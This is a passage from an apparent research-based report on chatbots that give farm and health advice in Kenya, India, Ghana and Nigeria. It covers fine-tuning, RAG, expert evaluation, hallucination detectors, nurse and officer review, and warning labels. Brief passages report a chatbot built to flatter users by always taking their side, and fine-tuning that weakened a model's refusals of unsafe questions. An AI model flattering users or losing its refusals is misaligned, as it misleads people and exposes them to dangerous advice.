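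More training data did not always help. The mixed training sets added examples that models had written or software had compiled from documents, videos and web pages. With 62,000 mixed examples, GPT-4o Mini's F1 score fell to 33.0%, below its score with no extra training. Llama 3 8B barely improved, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to train a small model to run offline on a phone.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse unsafe questions. In an exploratory test reported in *KrishokChat*, a small model refused them less often after training on farm answers. This is a serious side effect for a service that relies on refusals to prevent dangerous advice.

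The Bihar study didn't compare fine-tuning with RAG, so it doesn't show which is better. Its questions were in English, and the models it used are now old. A fine-tuned model is harder to keep current, and Singh and colleagues note that pesticide approvals and pests' resistance can change within one to three years. With RAG, an operator can replace a page the same day, but updating a fine-tuned model may require training it again. The researchers suggest combining the two, with fine-tuning for stable farming principles and RAG for information that changes quickly.

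### Testing answers against experts

The program in Kenya and Bihar created a test of 114 questions in English, with reference answers by agronomists. Some of the questions came from the agronomists and others from 28,896 questions that users had sent to the services. The program keeps the test private so that its answers don't end up in future models' training data. Agronomists then rated several language models' answers for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and whether a farmer could act on them.

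All the models received high ratings, with no statistically significant differences between them. This is encouraging, but 114 questions may be too few to reveal a difference that would matter across a million calls. The test also used written English questions, so it did not measure errors in speech recognition or translation.

These high ratings seem to conflict with the Bihar study, in which untrained models gave only about a quarter of the experts' facts. The studies used different models and questions, but their scoring methods probably explain much of the gap. An agronomist may rate a sensible answer about fertilizing maize highly even if it includes only three of the ten things she would have said, whereas a fact-by-fact comparison penalizes every omission, including minor ones. The comparison is more useful to an operator worried about missing safety instructions, while the ratings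 are a better guide to whether the advice is generally sound.

Agricultural questions also rarely have a single right answer. Collis and colleagues explain that the best advice depends on what the farmer grew before, how much fertilizer she has already used, and what she can find and afford. If two farmers ask how much fertilizer to put on their maize, and one of them applied some last week, the standard answer could be wasteful for her but right for the other. The agronomists also wrote multiple-choice questions, which are easier to grade but less like what farmers ask.

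Testing a model's answers can miss the reason a service fails. *Beyond the model*, by Kpodo, R and colleagues, recommends testing the whole service and the organization's safeguards as well as the model. It describes a farm app whose users tapped the words beside the language and price buttons instead of the buttons. A farmer who can't find the language setting may get an accurate answer in English and be unable to read it.

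The International Food Policy Research Institute is testing Farmer.Chat with farmers in India and Kenya. Reviewers will check whether its advice is correct and whether farmers can afford to follow it. The institute has not yet published official results.

### How well automated judges agree with experts

Experts can't read every answer, so operators increasingly use another language model to grade them. In the program's test, Collis and colleagues found that the model's ratings were similar to the agronomists' overall, though sometimes slightly lower. But the correlations between them were only low to medium. Two graders can give the same average rating and still disagree about which answers are bad. If an agronomist flags answer 12 as dangerous and the model flags only answer 80, relying on the model alone would let answer 12 through.

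The correlations may be low partly because the answers were good. When nearly all ratings are high, small differences in taste can determine the ranking. The automated judge still did better than measures that count shared words, which penalize correct answers that are worded differently. The judge seems adequate for spotting a generally poor model but not for certifying individual pesticide answers.

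The choice of automated measure can even determine whether a model appears to improve or get worse. In the fine-tuning study, GPT-4o Mini's F1 score rose from 37% to 52% after training, but its score fell from 0.72 to 0.68 on a measure that checks facts against Wikipedia, and from 0.81 to 0.76 on one that compares answers with retrieved documents. Singh and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia lacks the local farming knowledge the model had gained, but acknowledge that the model may also have started making claims that are harder to verify.

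### Error detectors in low-resource languages

A *hallucination detector* is software that estimates whether a model's answer is wrong, so that a service can withhold it. Some detectors ask the model the same question several times and look for inconsistent answers. Others examine the model's internal calculations as it begins to reply. Models make more errors in low-resource languages, so the detectors might fail there too.

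In January 2026, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues tested this in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, using four openly available models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. In one set of questions, about the capitals of places, Llama 70B correctly named the capital of Irion County, Texas, when asked in English or German but got it wrong in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The study scored the detectors by how often they would rate a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50%.

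On the questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 28% in Bengali and 25% in Urdu. The score of a detector that examined the models' internal calculations fell much less, from 79% to about 73% in Bengali and 71% in Urdu. The detector's score fell more on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, where it was about a fifth lower in Bengali than in English.

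However, the detector needs training examples in the language it will be used in. A closely related version scored 71% in Bengali after training on Bengali examples but only about 56% after training on English ones, which is not much better than guessing. Training on all five languages together worked nearly as well as training on each separately. An operator in Kenya would need a set of Gikuyu answers, with the wrong ones marked, before relying on such a detector for Gikuyu speakers.

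A detector that catches the same share of wrong answers in two languages will still miss more of them in the language with less accurate answers. Suppose it catches 70% of wrong answers in both English and Bengali. With the accuracy above, 100 English questions would produce 23 wrong answers, and the detector would miss about 7. In Bengali, 100 questions would produce 72 wrong answers, and it would miss about 22.

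Detectors that examine a model's internal calculations require access that companies selling commercial chatbots usually don't give. Asking the model the same question repeatedly avoids this problem but takes longer, and callers already wait several seconds. Datta and colleagues tested only questions with one short answer, so their results may not apply to a paragraph about pesticide in which a single number is wrong. A detector that looks for signs of uncertainty may also miss an error that the model repeats consistently because the error appeared in an outdated document.

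### Are vetted documents still worth the effort?

As general-purpose models improve, a small organization may reasonably ask whether it should still spend months collecting and checking manuals. The agronomists' high ratings suggest that models already contain a lot of farming knowledge. In the *KrishokChat* test, the passage raised the share of correct treatment answers by 28 points for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 8 points for Gemini 2.5, which had scored highest without it. A model that can search the web may also find newer information than a collection last updated in 2024. Collis and colleagues themselves say that a model's built-in knowledge might be enough for a quick launch, and that more capable AI agents may change the case for RAG.

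The argument is strongest for general questions, such as why leaves turn yellow, and weaker for the exact local facts that models often lack. Even with its 8-point gain, Gemini 2.5 matched the official treatment only about half the time, and a farmer can't tell which answers match. Web search doesn't fully solve this, since it may return advice for another country or crop.

Answering from documents also leaves what Collis and colleagues call a "paper trail". If a farmer complains about a dose, staff can find the page the answer came from, see whether the page or the model was wrong, and correct the error for everyone who asks later. Governments that closely scrutinize farm advice may require such a trail. When a model answers without documents, staff can only add an instruction or retrain the model, then test whether the error is gone.

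An operator with little money could therefore use a strong model for general questions and vet documents only for facts that are local, change often or could cause serious harm if wrong. A list of registered pesticides with their crops and doses would be a sensible place to start, because it is much shorter than a library of farming manuals and software can check an answer against it before the farmer hears it.

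## Sending uncertain answers to a nurse or extension officer

When a chatbot's documents don't contain an answer, the service can forward the question to a person who might know. In India, nurses answer village health workers' questions that a chatbot can't answer. In Ghana, extension officers approve an app's advice on crop pests before farmers see it. Both services rely on professionals who were already busy, and in the Indian study most of the forwarded questions never got an agreed answer.

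A professional can step in at three points:

| Arrangement | Example | What the user receives | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before the user sees the answer | Pezego in Ghana | Advice that an officer has approved | The advice arrives too late |
| Review afterward | Digital Green's experts, who correct Farmer.Chat's answers | An immediate answer that nobody has checked | The user acts before the correction |
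| A professional uses the chatbot for the user | Penda Health's clinics in Kenya | The professional's own advice | The professional accepts a wrong answer |

CataractBot, a WhatsApp service for cataract patients, answers at once and later sends a version that an expert has verified, according to Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers*. The later message helps only if the patient reads it and hasn't yet acted on the first answer.

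### How ASHABot consults nurses

Microsoft Research and the Indian nonprofit Khushi Baby built ASHABot for ASHAs, India's village health workers. The nurses who supervise them, called auxiliary nurse-midwives, have 18 months of training. As *ASHABot* describes it, a question goes through five steps:

1. The ASHA types a question on WhatsApp, records it, or taps one that the chatbot suggests.
2. Software searches documents chosen by doctors and gives the relevant passages to GPT-4, along with the question in Hindi and in English translation.
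3. If the passages contain an answer, the ASHA receives it. If they don't, the chatbot replies that it doesn't know. After a voice message, it also shows her what the software thought she said.
4. The system sends the unanswered question to several nurses, with her recording if she made one. Once three have given relevant replies, GPT-4 combines them and follows the majority if they disagree. A tie sends the question to more nurses.
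5. The ASHA gets the combined answer, and doctors decide whether to add it to the documents so that the chatbot can answer next time.

Sending both languages to GPT-4 prevents some translation errors. In an early test, the translation software turned "ASHA" into "hope", its meaning in Hindi. Later, when an ASHA asked about a baby's slow breathing, the speech software wrote "slow mother-in-law" because the Hindi words sound alike. The chatbot guessed what she meant and answered that question.

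Before the launch, test users asked 374 questions. The chatbot couldn't answer 75, and the testers marked nine (3%) of the other 299 answers as inaccurate. Three of these errors came from discrepancies in the government-approved documents, such as inconsistent doses. Two doctors, who rated different numbers of answers, gave average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%.

### What happened to the forwarded questions

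Twenty ASHAs and 15 nurses in Rajasthan used ASHABot for 107 days between May and August 2024:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Health questions from ASHAs | 1,612 |
| Questions the chatbot could not answer and forwarded | 264 |
| Requests for help sent to nurses | 6,915 |
| Requests nurses accepted | 1,491 |
| Replies from nurses | 788 |
| Questions that received a combined answer | 19 |
| Average wait for a combined answer | 58.6 hours |

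Only 7% of the forwarded questions got a combined answer, which took more than two days on average. By then, the ASHAs had usually found the answer elsewhere. Each nurse received an average of 461 requests, or more than four a day, and accepted about one in five.

The nurses had several reasons to ignore a request. The study didn't pay them, and some found the questions too basic for experienced ASHAs. Others feared that colleagues would judge them for admitting they didn't know. Some questions lacked necessary details, such as whether a dose was for a mother or her newborn, and the nurses had no way to ask. One nurse skipped a question about the BCG vaccine because the software had written "BCC", and she thought this was a vaccine she had never heard of. The original recordings could clear up such errors, but nurses didn't like playing them in public.

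The chatbot's suggested questions also created some of this work. ASHAs sent 1,040 of their 1,761 messages by tapping these suggestions, and nurses found that many of the harder medical questions came from them. An operator could reduce the load by suggesting only questions that the documents can answer.

Requiring answers from three nurses and taking the majority should improve reliability if the nurses' mistakes are independent. If each nurse is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But two of the nurses were neighbors who looked things up together and answered on each other's phones. If two of the three always give the same answer, that answer is always the majority, so the majority is right only 80% of the time.

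A nurse can also reject a correct answer. ASHABot told one ASHA that pregnant women should take iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach, but she had always recommended taking them at night after food. She asked her nurse, who agreed with her, although the researchers say the chatbot was right.

The larger gap is that nurses see only the questions the chatbot fails to answer. It answered 1,348 of the health questions itself. If 3% of those answers were wrong, as in the early test, about 40 errors reached ASHAs without a nurse seeing them. The research team monitored the conversations, but a larger service might not be able to.

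One ASHA accidentally gave two babies each other's vaccines in a crowded session and asked the chatbot what to do. It told her she could give the missed vaccine the following month. She was relieved because she would otherwise have visited both homes repeatedly to check on the babies. The advice may have been sound, but because the chatbot was confident in its answer, the system did not consult a nurse about the medication error.

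### ASHABot since the first study

ASHABot later expanded to 869 ASHAs, who had sent more than 24,000 messages by the time of Microsoft's undated article. That is about 28 each, compared with 88 in the 2024 study. The article says nurses' answers arrive "within hours" but gives no figures, and the wait in the 2024 records was much longer.

More recent evidence suggests that some ASHAs have stopped using it. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *We Are Tired of Explaining*, interviewed 20 ASHAs in southern Rajasthan. Nineteen knew of the chatbot, which appears on WhatsApp as ASHA Saheli, but none had used it in the past month. One blamed her workload, and another said she couldn't afford to use WhatsApp to give people information. We can't tell from 20 women in one district how many ASHAs across the state still use it. But a field worker regularly phoned the 2024 users to help and encourage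 them, so their enthusiasm may not predict how ASHAs use the chatbot without that support.

### An officer approves the advice in Ghana

People review more of Pezego's advice than of ASHABot's. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the app, which farmers in Ghana use to photograph and report crop pests. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, drafts the advice from a database of registered pesticides, and software checks the draft against pesticide rules. An extension officer from the farmer's area then approves or edits the draft. The farmer gets a notification and can call the officer from the app.

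The design also stores approved advice and reuses it when another report closely matches in crop, pest, growth stage and location. In a simulation of 1,240 reports, it reused stored advice for about 60%. This spares officers a lot of repetitive work, but if one of them approves a wrong dose, many later farmers could receive it.

Officers reviewed 135 drafts during training sessions. They approved 116 without substantive changes and corrected 19. Sixteen of the 19 needed changes to the choice or dose of pesticide, such as adding a local brand name or the exact amount to mix in a backpack sprayer, and nine needed stronger safety instructions. Even with a pesticide database and an automatic check, the officers still supplied details that a farmer needs to spray safely.

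Li and colleagues treat the officers' approval as proof that a draft was correct, so the app would have received a perfect score if officers had approved all 135 drafts without reading them. In a separate survey of 30 officers, 14 agreed that they had noticed the AI making mistakes. Li and colleagues describe this as mistakes in nearly half of the cases, but the question didn't measure how often mistakes happened.

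The researchers also surveyed 36 farmers in the Ashanti region, three-quarters of them men. Thirty-four agreed that an officer's check made them trust the advice more, and 33 trusted the app's recommendations. Before Pezego, 24 had dealt with pests by buying chemicals from a shop without advice, so officer-approved advice could well be an improvement.

The farmers' trust in the advice doesn't show that it was accurate. The survey didn't test whether they could spot wrong advice, and nobody compared their harvests with those of farmers without the app. The surveyed farmers answered an online form after trying Pezego in sessions run for the project, which may have encouraged favorable replies. If an officer's approval makes farmers trust all advice more, they will also be more likely to follow wrong advice that the officer missed.

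### Health professionals who use a chatbot themselves

A nurse who asks a chatbot and then advises the patient in her own words can leave out anything she knows is wrong, but she may not notice the mistake. In the experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues, ASHAs often said they would follow wrong advice, even on questions their training had covered.

Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, tested this arrangement in Lagos, Nigeria, in March 2024. Twelve doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers, who have less clinical training, each answered 15 real questions about pregnancy, newborns, family planning and sexually transmitted infections. They answered first with their usual resources and then with the free version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They received no training in using ChatGPT, and most pasted in the question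 word for word.

Four clinicians rated the answers on a five-point scale without knowing which ones had involved ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, the median scores for completeness and empathy rose from 3 to 4. The median for accuracy stayed at 4, although the ratings were somewhat higher. The extension workers improved the most. They were also the least likely to say that they sometimes disagreed with ChatGPT, with a median of 1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.5 for the doctors and nurses. They may therefore have been the least likely to catch its mistakes.

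The study couldn't show whether the professionals made ChatGPT's answers safer, because nobody rated ChatGPT's answers on their own. Everyone also answered first without ChatGPT and then with it, so some of the gain may have come from having already thought about the questions. The answers given with ChatGPT were 60% longer and used harder language. Eight women who compared a sample of the answers still found the ones given with ChatGPT easier to understand slightly more often than not. But all eight had finished secondary school and six had degrees, and a patient who reads poorly might have preferred the shorter answers.

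Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, used AI to check the work of its clinical officers. These officers diagnose and treat patients, usually after a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. GPT-4o looked for problems in the background while they typed their notes, according to WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. One officer said the tool led her to refer a child who needed a specialist. An earlier study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found that officers made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment when they used it.

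A randomized trial then tested whether patients did better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in June 2026, followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics from April to July 2025. Of the 103 clinical officers, 52 used the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI support and 2.0% of the others, according to the medical news site ReachMD, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the officers with AI support kept better notes, made better decisions, and spent less of their patients' money on antibiotics.

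Treatment failed for only about 200 patients in total, which left little room for improvement. Detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients, according to another medical site, Epocrates. The trial is therefore good evidence that trained clinicians can use such a tool without obvious harm. It is weak evidence on whether the tool makes patients healthier, and little can be learned from it about health workers with a few weeks of training.

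The two studies also used AI at different stages of the work. Penda's officers wrote down their own assessment before the software commented on it, while the workers in Lagos started with ChatGPT's answer. A professional who has already made a decision may find it easier to reject a bad suggestion, although neither study tested this.

### How many reviewers a service needs

Expert review becomes harder as a service grows. In Kenya, Jacaranda Health hired nurses to answer pregnant women's text messages when it received fewer than 100 questions a day. It now gets 15,000 a day and uses AI to interpret them and decide which are most urgent, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026).

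The number of reviewers needed is:

reviewers = questions per day × share sent for review × reviewers per question × minutes per review ÷ minutes each reviewer has per day

Suppose a service receives 15,000 questions a day and each review takes five minutes. Five minutes is plausible because half of the health workers in Lagos said they usually answered a patient's question in that time or less. A full-time reviewer might spend six hours a day reviewing, while a nurse or officer with other duties might spare 30 minutes.

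| What the service reviews | Reviews per day | Full-time reviewers | Staff with 30 minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% of questions, one reviewer each | 2,400 | 34 | 400 |
| 16% of questions, three reviewers each | 7,200 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Every question, one reviewer each | 15,000 | 209 | 2,500 |

ASHABot couldn't answer 16% of health questions. A large nonprofit might be able to hire 34 nurses, but finding 2,500 extension officers with half an hour to spare would be much harder, because those in the Pezego survey already supported an average of nearly 1,500 farmers each.

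These figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if questions arrive evenly and nobody ignores a request. ASHAs sent 37% of their messages between 5 and 9 a.m., and the nurses sent no replies after 5 p.m. If reviewers accept only one request in five, as the ASHABot nurses did, the service has to send requests to many more people or leave questions unanswered.

Software could choose which drafts most need human review. In the Pezego study, a larger model, GPT-5.5 Pro, flagged 18 of the 135 drafts, including 16 of the 19 that officers had corrected. If officers had read only those 18, they would have skipped most of the reading but missed three drafts that needed changes. Whether that is acceptable depends on the errors in those three drafts. An omitted note about when to check for insects would matter much less than a wrong dose.

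### Emergencies

A two-day delay may be harmless when an ASHA is curious about eye donation, but a woman who is bleeding in pregnancy needs help immediately. In an emergency, a service that holds every answer for review could therefore be more dangerous than one that answers at once with a few mistakes.

Some advice doesn't need to wait for an expert. A service could detect danger signs in a message, immediately send an instruction doctors have already approved, such as to go to the nearest clinic, and have a nurse call afterward. Jacaranda's system flags messages that may need immediate care. But software that sorts questions by urgency can make mistakes too. If it transcribes a mother's "slow breathing" as "slow mother-in-law", it may put her question at the end of the queue.

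Delays can also hurt farmers, because a caterpillar outbreak can get much worse while a farmer waits for an officer to answer a report. Pezego's call button may help, but only if the farmer has a signal and the officer picks up. Of the 36 farmers, 34 said the button was useful for urgent problems. In the officers' survey, 70% said that before they had the app, they usually took between two and 24 hours to give a pest recommendation. The study doesn't report how long farmers now wait for approved advice.

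### Reviewers who approve without reading

Reading a draft should take less time than writing an answer. If a review took one minute instead of five, the example would need seven full-time reviewers instead of 34. But a reviewer with a long list may start approving drafts after a glance once several in a row have been good. The service would see a high approval rate and couldn't tell from its records whether anyone had read the drafts carefully.

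Careless review could be worse than no review. Suppose an app produces 1,000 drafts and 100 are wrong. Farmers follow half of the wrong answers when nobody has checked them, but 90% when an officer's approval appears beside them. All these figures are assumptions:

| | Wrong answers that reach farmers | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 50 |
| Officers catch 80% of errors | 20 | 18 |
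| Officers catch 20% of errors | 80 | 72 |

With these numbers, officers have to catch at least 44% of the errors for their approval to reduce the number of wrong answers farmers follow. Their approval would also persuade farmers to follow more of the 900 correct answers, so even careless review might do some good overall. The harm is more likely to outweigh that good if the errors involve poisonous chemicals.

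An operator can measure how often officers approve wrong answers by adding drafts with known mistakes to their queue and counting the approvals, as long as it stops those drafts from reaching farmers. It could also limit how many drafts each officer reviews in a day. The *ASHABot* paper suggests daily limits to protect nurses from overwork, and these might also keep reviewers attentive.

### General-purpose chatbots have no local reviewer

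ChatGPT may tell a parent to see a doctor, but it doesn't send the question to a nurse in the parent's district and relay the reply. Its developer would struggle to arrange this. If each of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 asked one health question a week, and 16% of the questions needed a five-minute review, about 311,000 reviewers would each have to work 30 hours a week. They would also need to know each user's language, local medicines and nearest clinic.

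In practice, a general-purpose chatbot's answer gets checked only if the user happens to ask someone about it, and that person may be using the same chatbot. Ten of the 36 health workers in the Lagos study had used ChatGPT for medical purposes before taking part.

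## Warnings, confidence signals and user training

Users of general-purpose chatbots get no expert review, only small print saying that AI can make mistakes. The farmer in Anhui who lost his sesame never noticed it. Warnings, confidence labels, simpler wording and user training cost much less than expert review, but they don't correct a wrong answer, so they only help if people treat that answer differently. In experiments, general warnings have changed what people think of a chatbot more than what they do with its answers. More specific signals look more promising, at least for people who can read them and check the answer.

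### Warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes

Warning labels may be a weak safeguard, according to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026). The article is based on *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 earlier studies, which concludes that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covers. The review had no participants of its own, so it gives no single figure for how much a warning reduces reliance on wrong answers.

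Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A farmer may doubt a pesticide dose, have no way to check it, and spray anyway. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured doubt directly. So when a warning fails, the studies seldom show whether people ignored it or believed it but couldn't act on it.

One of the 18 studies tested ChatGPT's own warning. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read an argument for the other, which they believed came from ChatGPT. Half of them also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

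These students rarely took the chatbot's advice, so there was little reliance for the warning to reduce. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so changing a diagnosis wasn't necessarily a mistake. The estimate is imprecise too, since the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The trial is therefore weak evidence about people like the ASHAs in Rajasthan, who said they would follow more than half of the wrong answers they saw.

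A warning that reduces reliance on a chatbot may reduce it for good and bad advice alike. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with a chatbot's help. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighted uncertain words, and answers that users had to work out from hints. Each reduced overreliance in some settings, but in general none made people better at deciding when to follow the advice. Some participants became more confident after deciding badly.

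Warnings can also lower people's opinion of a chatbot without weakening its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying the chatbot was AI. A second version added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

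The two stronger banners reduced trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. No banner clearly changed how right people felt they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A small benefit is still possible. The plausible range for both stronger banners' effect on feeling in the right extended to about 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The experiment was about flattery, and Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the results apply to hallucinations. But the two can overlap, as when a chatbot agrees with a mother who trusts a useless herbal cure.

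More specific warnings may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which telling participants that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. Of those who received this message, 79% remembered it afterward. However, nearly 30% of the people who had seen no label remembered seeing one that identified the chatbot as AI, so an operator can't learn much by asking users whether they noticed a warning.

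Blanchard and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. A farm service could apply this by saying, "I sometimes get doses wrong, so ask someone to read you the label before you mix." The farmer would then know which part of the answer to doubt and how to check it, which she wouldn't learn from "AI can make mistakes."

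Operators may prefer a general warning because it is easy to add and seems to protect them from blame, but that protection is limited. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Blanchard and colleagues point out that an organization may also undermine its own warning by advertising the chatbot as reliable.

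### Confidence labels and colored highlights

A confidence label shows how likely an answer is to be right, so it could in principle lead people to doubt only the less reliable answers. Warren and colleagues tested several such labels in June 2025 on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Half of the answers were meant to be wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug five times too high.

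Some screenshots showed confidence as a label, a speech bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others showed source icons, either alone or with a sentence such as one advising the reader to double-check elsewhere. A comparison group saw only the answer.

The researchers assigned high- and low-confidence signals to answers regardless of whether the answers were correct. Among people who saw a signal, correct answers received an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5 and wrong answers 3.62. High-confidence answers also averaged 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62, so the signals affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

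The low-confidence signals made people slightly more doubtful of both right and wrong answers. They contained no information about which answers were right, so they could hardly have helped people tell the two apart. The experiment shows that people respond to such signals and that an inaccurate one can mislead them, but it can't show how much an accurate one would help. It also measured opinions, not whether anyone would have taken the drug.

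Participants were more skeptical of medical answers than of the others, but the researchers found no sign that this helped them spot the wrong ones. Once participants learned whether an answer was correct, the type of signal no longer affected their trust. Trust fell especially far when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. A farmer may never find out that an answer was wrong, or may find out only when her crop dies.

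People also disagree about what confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already verified its answer, so an "85%" label would give her a reason not to check it herself.

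Signals that match a model's real accuracy can improve people's judgment. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which people became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones when the wording of the explanations reflected the model's actual confidence.

Color can also help if readers have a source to check against. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, gave 12 people chatbot answers, in Japanese, about fictional company documents, and planted errors in many of the answers. The participants could open the documents while answering a quiz about their contents. Software highlighted doubtful sentences in one color, or used two colors to distinguish claims that contradicted the documents from claims that the documents didn't support.

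| What readers saw | Quiz questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| One color | 84.4% |
| Two colors | 87.5% |
| Two colors and written explanations | 86.9% |

Highlighting in a single color accounted for most of the improvement, and the differences among the three highlighted versions could be due to chance. Participants tended to rank versions with more information as more useful, although the explanations brought no measurable gain. An operator who chose a display by asking users which they liked could therefore add text that doesn't help them.

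The highlighting software was unusually reliable because it could compare each sentence with the right document. It flagged all 104 planted errors and only 19 of the 501 accurate sentences. In a smaller follow-up, deliberately wrong highlights were associated with lower quiz scores. Highlighting would probably be wrong more often in a low-resource language, where the service may not find the right document.

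Suppose a less reliable detector examines 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and flags seven of the wrong ones and nine of the correct ones. A farmer with nobody to ask can either ignore the flags or reject all 16 flagged answers, which avoids seven mistakes but loses nine pieces of good advice. The flags are much more useful to a farmer who can ask an extension officer, because she needs to check 16 answers instead of 100 and can keep the nine good ones.

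### Signals for people who cannot read them

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who could read a screen easily, many of them students or regular users of AI. Understanding a percentage requires some knowledge of numbers as well as the ability to read, and a colored highlight is useless on a phone call. Blanchard and colleagues found that sources help because they make checking easier, so a source may lose most of its benefit if the user can't open or read it.

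Pervez, Rahat and colleagues (2026) note in *(Mis-)Informed Consent* that people with limited literacy often rely on relatives to install their apps. If a warning appears only when someone first opens the chatbot, the relative who set it up may be the only person who reads it.

Searches of recent research papers found no test of whether spoken warnings, pictures, simple color signals or follow-up questions help people with low literacy reject a chatbot's wrong answers, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest work is on other kinds of risk.

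Pervez and colleagues studied how 34 factory workers in Lahore, Pakistan, understood the permissions that phone apps request, such as access to contacts. The ten women averaged two years of schooling and the 24 men nearly eight. The researchers found that 85% of the workers didn't understand basic permissions. They then tried AI-written summaries, with and without pictures of what could go wrong.

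They chose such pictures partly because abstract symbols often fail. In earlier research, people with low literacy thought a padlock, which designers use to mean "secure", meant they couldn't get in. Photographs and concrete examples were clearer. A picture of a farmer reading a pesticide label to her neighbor might therefore work better than a warning triangle. But the apps in this study were for loans, gambling and trading, and many were predatory, so frightening people away from them could be a success. A frightening picture beside every chatbot answer would put people off good advice as well as bad.

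A phone service could express doubt in words, for example by saying "I'm not sure about this" before stating a dose. According to Warren and colleagues, earlier research with written answers found that people's reactions depend heavily on how a chatbot phrases its uncertainty, so a phrase that works in English may need testing again in Swahili. A spoken warning also takes up time in a short reply, and callers may stop listening to it if they hear it before every answer.

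The sound of the voice could also signal doubt. *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) compared speech, text and charts for presenting uncertain temperature forecasts. For the spoken versions, the researchers slowed the computer voice and lowered its pitch slightly on important words. Farmers are used to uncertain forecasts, so this might suit advice about planting. But a listener could easily hear a slow, deep voice as authoritative.

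A service could also ask the caller a question before she acts. Wadhwa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which prompts such as "are you sure?" reduced overreliance by making people pause. The service could ask, "What does the label on your bottle say?" Someone who can't read the label might then think to ask the shopkeeper. The question could also reveal that the speech software had misheard the product's name, though it would make the call longer.

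### Should a chatbot sound official?

In the Rajasthan experiment, messages written in the health department's style helped trained workers tell right answers from wrong ones, while messages written in a friendly colleague's style led them to follow nearly every answer. The experiment tested only written messages, so the result may not hold for speech.

Other ASHAs reacted to official backing in the opposite way. They trusted ASHABot more because its welcome messages mentioned its partnership with Rajasthan's health ministry. One told the researchers that "whatever the government says is correct", according to *ASHABot*. Official backing can evidently prompt a health worker to remember her training or persuade her that she doesn't need to. For a mother without that training, it may only make a chatbot's mistakes more believable.

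An official voice may also discourage people from asking questions. One ASHA in Rajasthan said she could ask the friendly chatbot about menstruation or family planning, but felt judged by the official one. Another complained that the official one was "checking me instead of helping me". People who avoid asking a chatbot embarrassing questions avoid being misled by its answers, but also lose any help it could give.

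Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the chatbot use a friendly voice while someone explores a topic, then switch to an official one and cite a guideline when she asks about a dose or a referral. They also propose combining the two, by saying that a named local ASHA did something and that the health department recommends it. They have tested neither idea. The combination could be especially dangerous when the answer is wrong, because it would have the credibility of both a colleague and the government.

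In the experiment, the researchers invented the colleague's advice and told participants so afterward. A real service shouldn't claim that Radhika from the next village gave some advice unless she did, or that a guideline supports an answer unless someone has checked. A service can earn trust more safely by admitting when it doesn't know something. ASHAs trusted ASHABot partly because it sometimes answered "I don't know".

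An operator can make a chatbot polite without having it pose as a colleague or friend. Blanchard and colleagues list a 2025 quiz experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin in which politeness made people less susceptible to a chatbot's hallucinations.

### Making answers simpler

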